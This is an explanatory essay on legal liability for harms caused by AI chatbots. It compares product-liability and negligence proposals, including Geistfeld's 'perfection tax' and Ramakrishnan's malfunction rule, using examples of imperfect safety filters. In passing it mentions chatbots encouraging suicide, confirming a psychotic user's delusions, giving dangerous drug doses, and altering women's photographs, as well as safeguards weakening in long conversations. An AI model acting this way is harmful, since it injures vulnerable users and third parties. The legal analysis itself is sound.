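Under the AI LEAD Act, the weakening would probably be part of the design even though the developer never wanted it. To prove careless design, Karl would need an alternative, such as a separate filter that checks each reply for dangerous instructions. Suppose the filter cut the failure rate in long conversations from 25% to 5%. It would have stopped 20 of every 25 harmful replies, so there is an 80% chance it would have stopped the one that hurt him. That meets the bill's standard of proof, which is "more likely than not". He would also have to show that leaving the filter out made the chatbot "not reasonably safe", and the developer would point to the harmless conversations the filter would interrupt. If he relied on strict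 liability instead, he might not need to propose an alternative, depending on how courts read the bill.

The help page would be more useful to the developer in America, where it might defeat the warning claim but not the design claim. If Karl won there, he could seek both the €3,000 in wages and the €2,000 he spent on supplements. In Europe he could recover the wages, because he lost them through his injury, but not the cost of the supplements.

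## Proposals for what should count as an AI malfunction

Karl's case concerns a safeguard that worked most of the time. Neither the EU directive nor the AI LEAD Act specifies how often a safeguard may fail before the product is defective. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements shaped American product law, is drafting principles on AI that might do so. Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale are the project's two Reporters, the scholars who write the drafts. Each published an article on AI liability in 2026, and they disagree about what a malfunction is and which branch of law should deal with it.

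The American Law Institute approved the project in October 2024. Geistfeld said at the time that courts had decided too few AI cases for anyone to restate the law, so the institute is writing principles based on existing tort law instead. According to its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the principles will cover only bodily injury and property damage for now, so they would not cover the man who lost his savings on a restaurant. *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists judges, professors and practising lawyers among the participants, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The institute scheduled an online meeting about a draft for 26 June 2026, but only members and participants can read the drafts.

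### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Geistfeld objects to the way the Third Restatement defines a malfunction. As he summarises it in the abstract of his July 2026 article, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a physical product malfunctions, the cause is almost always a manufacturing defect, so the Third Restatement's drafters defined both by the manufacturer's manifest intent.
2. This works for an airbag, whose maker intends it only to respond to certain physical triggers.
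3. Developers typically code an AI safety measure as a goal of prevention, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". What they manifestly intend is then the safe outcome itself.
4. Every harm that the measure was supposed to prevent therefore departs from manifest intent and counts as a malfunction, however careful the developer was and however unavoidable the failure.

The developer would be strictly liable for each of these harms. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises companies for adding safety measures that are good but imperfect.

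Geistfeld's remedy is to return to section 402A. Building on work by the law professor Michael Green, he argues that the section rests on a warranty that tort law imposes on sellers, under which a product must not malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. Lawyers widely assume instead that its drafters were thinking of manufacturing defects. On Geistfeld's reading, a defect depends on how the product performs, whether or not it matches its blueprint, so an AI safeguard malfunctions if it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned of the remaining dangers don't expect a safeguard to remove all risk, so a single harm no longer proves a malfunction.

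Geistfeld had defended the consumer expectations test before. According to a review in Jotwell, he argued that the Third Restatement's drafters rejected the test because academics disliked it, not because courts had abandoned it. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute had criticized "the uninformed safety expectations of uninformed consumers". His new proposal partly addresses that criticism, because it is based on what consumers would expect once they are informed.

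The tax's effect depends on how good the safeguard is. Suppose a chatbot without a filter would give 100,000 dangerous answers about drug doses a year, and one in ten would injure someone, at an average loss of $200,000. A filter that misses one dangerous answer in 10,000 would let 10 through, causing one injury. The developer would pay $200,000 a year after preventing 9,999 injuries, so the tax would hardly deter it. But if the best available filter caught only half of the dangerous answers, 5,000 people would still be injured and the developer would owe $1 billion a year. The tax is therefore heaviest where danger is hard to detect, as when a suicidal user gives an innocent reason for a question.

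A company with no filter would owe nothing for malfunctions, since it never set out to prevent the answers a filter would block. It could still lose a design claim if a filter was feasible and worth its cost. Liability for malfunctions would therefore mainly discourage safeguards that design law doesn't already require. Courts might also reduce this deterrent, because the malfunction doctrine requires the kind of incident that ordinarily results from a defect, and an occasional miss by a good filter may not qualify.

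### Whether developers build safeguards this way

Geistfeld's third step is the most doubtful. It fits written instructions, such as xAI's prompt forbidding Grok to create child sexual abuse material, but fits other safeguards less well. OpenAI's moderation software, for example, scores messages for harmful content. A developer that uses these scores to block messages has to choose a threshold, much like an airbag's trigger, and so decide how many dangerous messages to miss to avoid interrupting harmless ones.

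Training is even further from a coded goal. Ramakrishnan describes it as an automated trial-and-error search in which a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are "discovered rather than designed". The developer rewards some answers, discourages others and measures the result, without writing a goal such as "filter harmful content" into the weights.

Geistfeld could reply that manifest intent is what is evident from outside, and that users see a filter against harmful answers and know nothing about thresholds. But passengers don't know an airbag's triggers either, and they see a device meant to protect them. Whether a product has malfunctioned then depends on how broadly a court describes the maker's intent. A filter that lets through a dangerous answer scoring 0.8 has worked if the developer meant to block every answer scoring above 0.9, but has failed if the developer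 meant to stop dangerous answers. Both descriptions of the intent are accurate. The narrow one would remove the perfection tax without relying on consumers' expectations, but it would also let the developer set its own standard by choosing the threshold, which is a good reason to want a standard from outside the company.

Under Christiano's definition of alignment, a system can try to do what someone wants, fail, and still be aligned. A model that tries to withhold dangerous doses but overlooks one lacks ability, but it isn't misaligned. This definition doesn't much help an injured person, who needs to know how reliable the safeguard should have been. It treats a model that tries and fails half the time as being as aligned as one that fails once in 10,000 attempts, and it is hard to apply to a simple classifier, which isn't trying to do anything in a useful sense.

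### A test for specific expectations

Masterman and Viscusi (2020), in *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, proposed a way to use expectations without deciding how much safety people expect. No buyer has expectations about every one of a car's 30,000 or so parts, but buyers do know that an airbag is supposed to make a crash less dangerous.

Under the ordinary expectations test, a product is defective if it is riskier than people expect, so jurors have to estimate how large the actual and expected risks are. Under the specific test, it is defective if people expected it to reduce a particular risk and it instead increased that risk compared with not having the product, so jurors only have to work out the direction of each change. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 crashes would kill the driver without an airbag and that buyers expect the airbag to cut this to 4. If the true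 figure is 6, the airbag is defective under the ordinary test but not the specific one. If it is 12, the airbag is defective under both. Where people have no specific expectation, courts would use the risk-utility test.

To find out whether people see such failures as different, Masterman and Viscusi ran an experiment with 128 undergraduates at Vanderbilt University. Each student started with $15 and made five choices between a safe car part costing $1 and a cheaper one with a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of a defect. A defect cost them between $1.25 and $1.75 of their balance. The parts were airbags, seatbelts, an autopilot, air conditioning and petrol caps. For each part, they randomly assigned a possible defect that either reversed the part's purpose or was unrelated to it. A defective autopilot, for example, either failed to detect other cars and ran into one at low speed, or burned extra fuel.

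After each choice, the students set a fine of $0 to $20,000 for a manufacturer that had sold parts with the same defect. They knew that its customers had already received compensation. The average fine was $4,420 when the defect reversed the part's purpose and $2,711 when it didn't. The gap was widest for seatbelts, at $2,827, and narrowest for petrol caps, at $991, where it was not statistically significant. Students were also 20 percentage points more likely to call a purpose-reversing defect severe, although the descriptions gave the same financial harm for both kinds.

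Some of this outrage may have been about injury rather than betrayed expectations, because the bad airbag fired shrapnel at the driver while the comparison airbag only left a warning light on. The air conditioner is a fairer comparison because neither of its faults, blowing hot air or smelling unpleasant, hurt anyone. Students still fined the maker significantly more for the hot air, though they did not judge its conduct significantly more harshly. The experiment is modest evidence about chatbots, since the participants were students at one university imposing hypothetical fines over car parts.

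The test has a serious gap for safeguards. Masterman and Viscusi accept that a firm would take only enough care to keep its product from increasing the risk. A suicide filter that did nothing would pass, since it would leave the risk unchanged. The filter might fail the test if people relied on it, as drivers relax when a car steers itself, because the risk could then rise above p₀. Otherwise the injured person would have to rely on the risk-utility test. The EU directive is stricter, because a court may count a smoke alarm's failure to warn of a fire against the alarm.

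### Whether a warning can lower the standard

If adequately warned consumers don't expect perfection, a developer has a reason to warn them about everything. Geistfeld's proposal offers some protection against this. Sellers can't disclaim the warranty he finds in section 402A, so a developer could not escape liability by announcing that it accepts none. A warning differs from a disclaimer because it changes what people expect, although a single sentence on a help page could be an attempt at both.

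The warning must also be adequate and concern a danger inherent in the product. A danger that the developer could remove cheaply is presumably not inherent. But to decide whether a danger is inherent, a court would have to compare the product with a safer design, which brings in much of the risk-utility test that the proposal seemed to replace.

The students bought the risky part 40.1% of the time when the possible defect reversed its purpose and 43.5% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. People who know about a risk seem willing to accept it at the right price, even when they would be outraged to see it imposed on someone else without warning. But these students knew the exact probability of a defect and what it would cost them, and they could buy a safe part for a little more. Users learn none of this from a notice under a chat window that the chatbot can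 make mistakes. If courts accepted only warnings that came close to what the students had, developers would find it hard to use warnings to lower the standard.

Even a good warning reaches only people who read it. George McGee hadn't read Tesla's manual, and Naibel Benavides, a bystander, had no reason to. A rule based on what warned consumers expect needs a separate standard for what bystanders may expect. Otherwise, the developer's warning to its customers will reduce the rights of people who never saw it.

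### Comparing the model with a careful person

An older idea was to apply negligence law's standard of reasonable care to AI. In 2024 the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and proposed holding the people who design and use them liable for failing to take reasonable care. Other scholars wanted to apply the standard to the system itself. In a 2025 article on "reasonable AI", Mihailis Diamantis discussed comparing a system's performance with a statistical baseline, such as the error rate of people doing the same work. Geistfeld had suggested something similar for self-driving cars in 2017.

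The comparison makes sense for driving, where there are many human crashes to count. Ramakrishnan argues that it fails for general-purpose models. If nearly all doctors diagnose an illness with the same model, the model's error rate becomes the profession's error rate, so the model can never fall below the standard. For some failures, such as an AI assistant that runs a house burning it down, there is no obvious person to compare with.

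He also points out that a model can behave reasonably even when its developer has not. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because of an error in a database the developer attached to it. The model may have had good reason to trust the database, but that shouldn't excuse a developer who chose it carelessly. He therefore thinks courts should judge the developer's care and not the model's.

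### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to produce evidence that the defendant took too little care, or the judge will not let the jury decide. Ramakrishnan would let an AI model's malfunction count as that evidence. He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together:

- the model acts much as a person might, and in a way that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort like fraud;
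- the model violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of third parties.

The rule borrows from the malfunction doctrine in product liability law and from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a negligence rule that lets jurors infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. Someone who proved a malfunction could reach the jury without an expert witness. The jury could still find for the developer if the developer had evidence of careful testing. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. Under either version, the injured person would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so OpenAI would keep its best defence in *Raine*.

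The main practical benefit is that lawsuits become cheaper and more predictable, which also raises the value of settlements. Expert witnesses may be hard to find, because many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of these companies founded many of the leading independent testing groups, which also depend on the companies for access to models. He also thinks the inference is fair, because if a model behaves outrageously, its developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

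Ramakrishnan believes that both definitions cover a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide or confirms a psychotic user's belief that his family wants to kill him. It is doubtful that the first definition covers the case of the delusion, since a person who sincerely agrees with a friend's delusions usually commits no crime. That case would have to fall under the definition based on expectations, which raises the old difficulty of deciding which expectations are clear. The answer matters less than in Geistfeld's proposal, however, because a judge who finds a malfunction under Ramakrishnan's rule only sends the case to the jury.

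Including third parties is an advantage because the women whose photographs Grok altered could rely on their own expectations, whatever the people who requested the changes wanted.

The rule would make carelessness easier to prove, but it would not by itself extend the law to new kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying clever things about the markets. The trader owes nothing to someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips. Under current law, a developer likewise owes nothing to a customer defrauded by its sales agent, however careless the developer was. His proposed wider duty of care would protect that customer. But he rejects a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, because users might then sue when a company withdraws a model they love, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

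### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Besides models used only inside a company, Ramakrishnan points to two other cases that negligence covers but product law misses because nobody has sold the model. A thief might steal a dangerous model from a developer with poor security, or a developer might release a model for free and with no commercial motive.

He also thinks that product law asks jurors the wrong question about many AI failures. Suppose a developer has a separate model that monitors all its chatbots for misuse, and this monitor misses an attack. If the monitor is part of the product, the victim can claim that the product was defective. If the monitor runs on separate machines and never sends anything back to the chatbots, it is hard to call it part of what the developer sold. If the developer pays people to review suspicious conversations and they miss the attack, no design is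 at fault. In a negligence case, jurors can instead ask whether the developer's precautions as a whole were good enough.

His third complaint is that product law concentrates on consumers. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), people injured by a weapon made from fertiliser sued the fertiliser's manufacturer. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

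The usual argument for product law is that outsiders can examine a product more easily than a company's conduct. An essay in Lawfare traces strict liability to Justice Roger Traynor's observation that manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets "beyond the ken of the general public". That describes AI training very well. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule solves part of this problem, since the injured person can start from what the model did. But the developer can then reply with test records that it wrote and chose, and the injured person again needs an expert to challenge them. The stronger version of his rule would help more, because a jury left unsure by the records would have to find against the developer.

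Ramakrishnan does not rule out strict product liability for outrageous malfunctions. He worries that broader strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful models, because they would pay for all the harm while most of the benefit went to other people. The case for negligence is most convincing for accidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, where nobody had sold anything, and weaker for ordinary chatbots, whose users are in much the same position as the buyers Traynor wanted to protect.

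### One missed answer in 10,000

The drug-dose filter shows how the proposals differ. Suppose its developer tested it thoroughly, told every user that it misses about one dangerous answer in 10,000, and advised them to check doses with a pharmacist. Rosa asks about her heart medicine, is told a dose ten times too high, takes it and spends a week in hospital.

| Standard | Did the filter malfunction? | What follows for Rosa |
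|---|---|---|
| Manifest intent, as Geistfeld reads it | Yes | Compensation without proof of carelessness |
| Geistfeld's proposal | Probably not | She has to attack the design or the warning |
| Specific expectations | Probably not | The risk-utility test |
| Statistical comparison with pharmacists | Probably not | Her claim probably fails |
| Ramakrishnan's rule | Perhaps | If so, the jury decides whether the developer was careless |

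The filter passes the specific expectations test because it made dangerous answers far rarer. Rosa might have a stronger argument under another passage, in which Masterman and Viscusi ask whether a defect caused the kind of harm the component was supposed to prevent. She suffered that kind of harm, but the filter only failed to stop it. Their examples are of parts that cause harm themselves, such as an airbag that explodes without a crash.

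The filter lets through one in 10,000 dangerous answers. That figure can't be compared directly with a pharmacist's error rate, which is the share of all answers that are dangerous. If the chatbot answers 100 million questions about doses a year and 10 dangerous answers get through, its error rate is one in 10 million. A pharmacist who made a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 answers would make them 100 times as often.

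Under Ramakrishnan's rule, Rosa would have to rely on a clear safety expectation, because a pharmacist who misstates a dose is usually careless rather than criminal. She could argue that anyone would expect a chatbot with a dose filter not to recommend ten times the right dose. The developer would answer that it had told her the filter missed some errors. If the judge let the case go to the jury, the jurors would probably conclude from the test records that the developer had been careful, unless it had overlooked something simple, such as checking each answer against a published maximum dose. That omission would also help Rosa under the risk-utility test. For a well-tested filter, then, several of the proposals depend on whether one more precaution was worth its cost.

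Ramakrishnan's first definition and Geistfeld's proposal again lead to different results when the filter misses an outrageous answer. Suppose a filter meant to stop the chatbot from encouraging suicide lets such a message through once in 10,000 times. Under Ramakrishnan's definition, the family's case would reach the jury however rare the failure, because a person who sent that message might be committing a crime. Under Geistfeld's proposal, the developer could argue that warned users expected an occasional miss. A court could answer that no warning is adequate for a failure of that kind, but its decision would then depend on the meaning of "adequate" and hardly at all on what anyone expected.

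An average can also hide where the failures happen. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 dangerous answers about doses arise in very long conversations, and that all 10 misses are among them. The filter then misses one dangerous answer in 10 in those conversations and none elsewhere. If Rosa had been talking to the chatbot for weeks, her risk was 1,000 times what the developer's figure suggested, even though the figure was correct as an average. Geistfeld's proposal would then favour her, because the filter performed far more dangerously than the warning had led her to expect.
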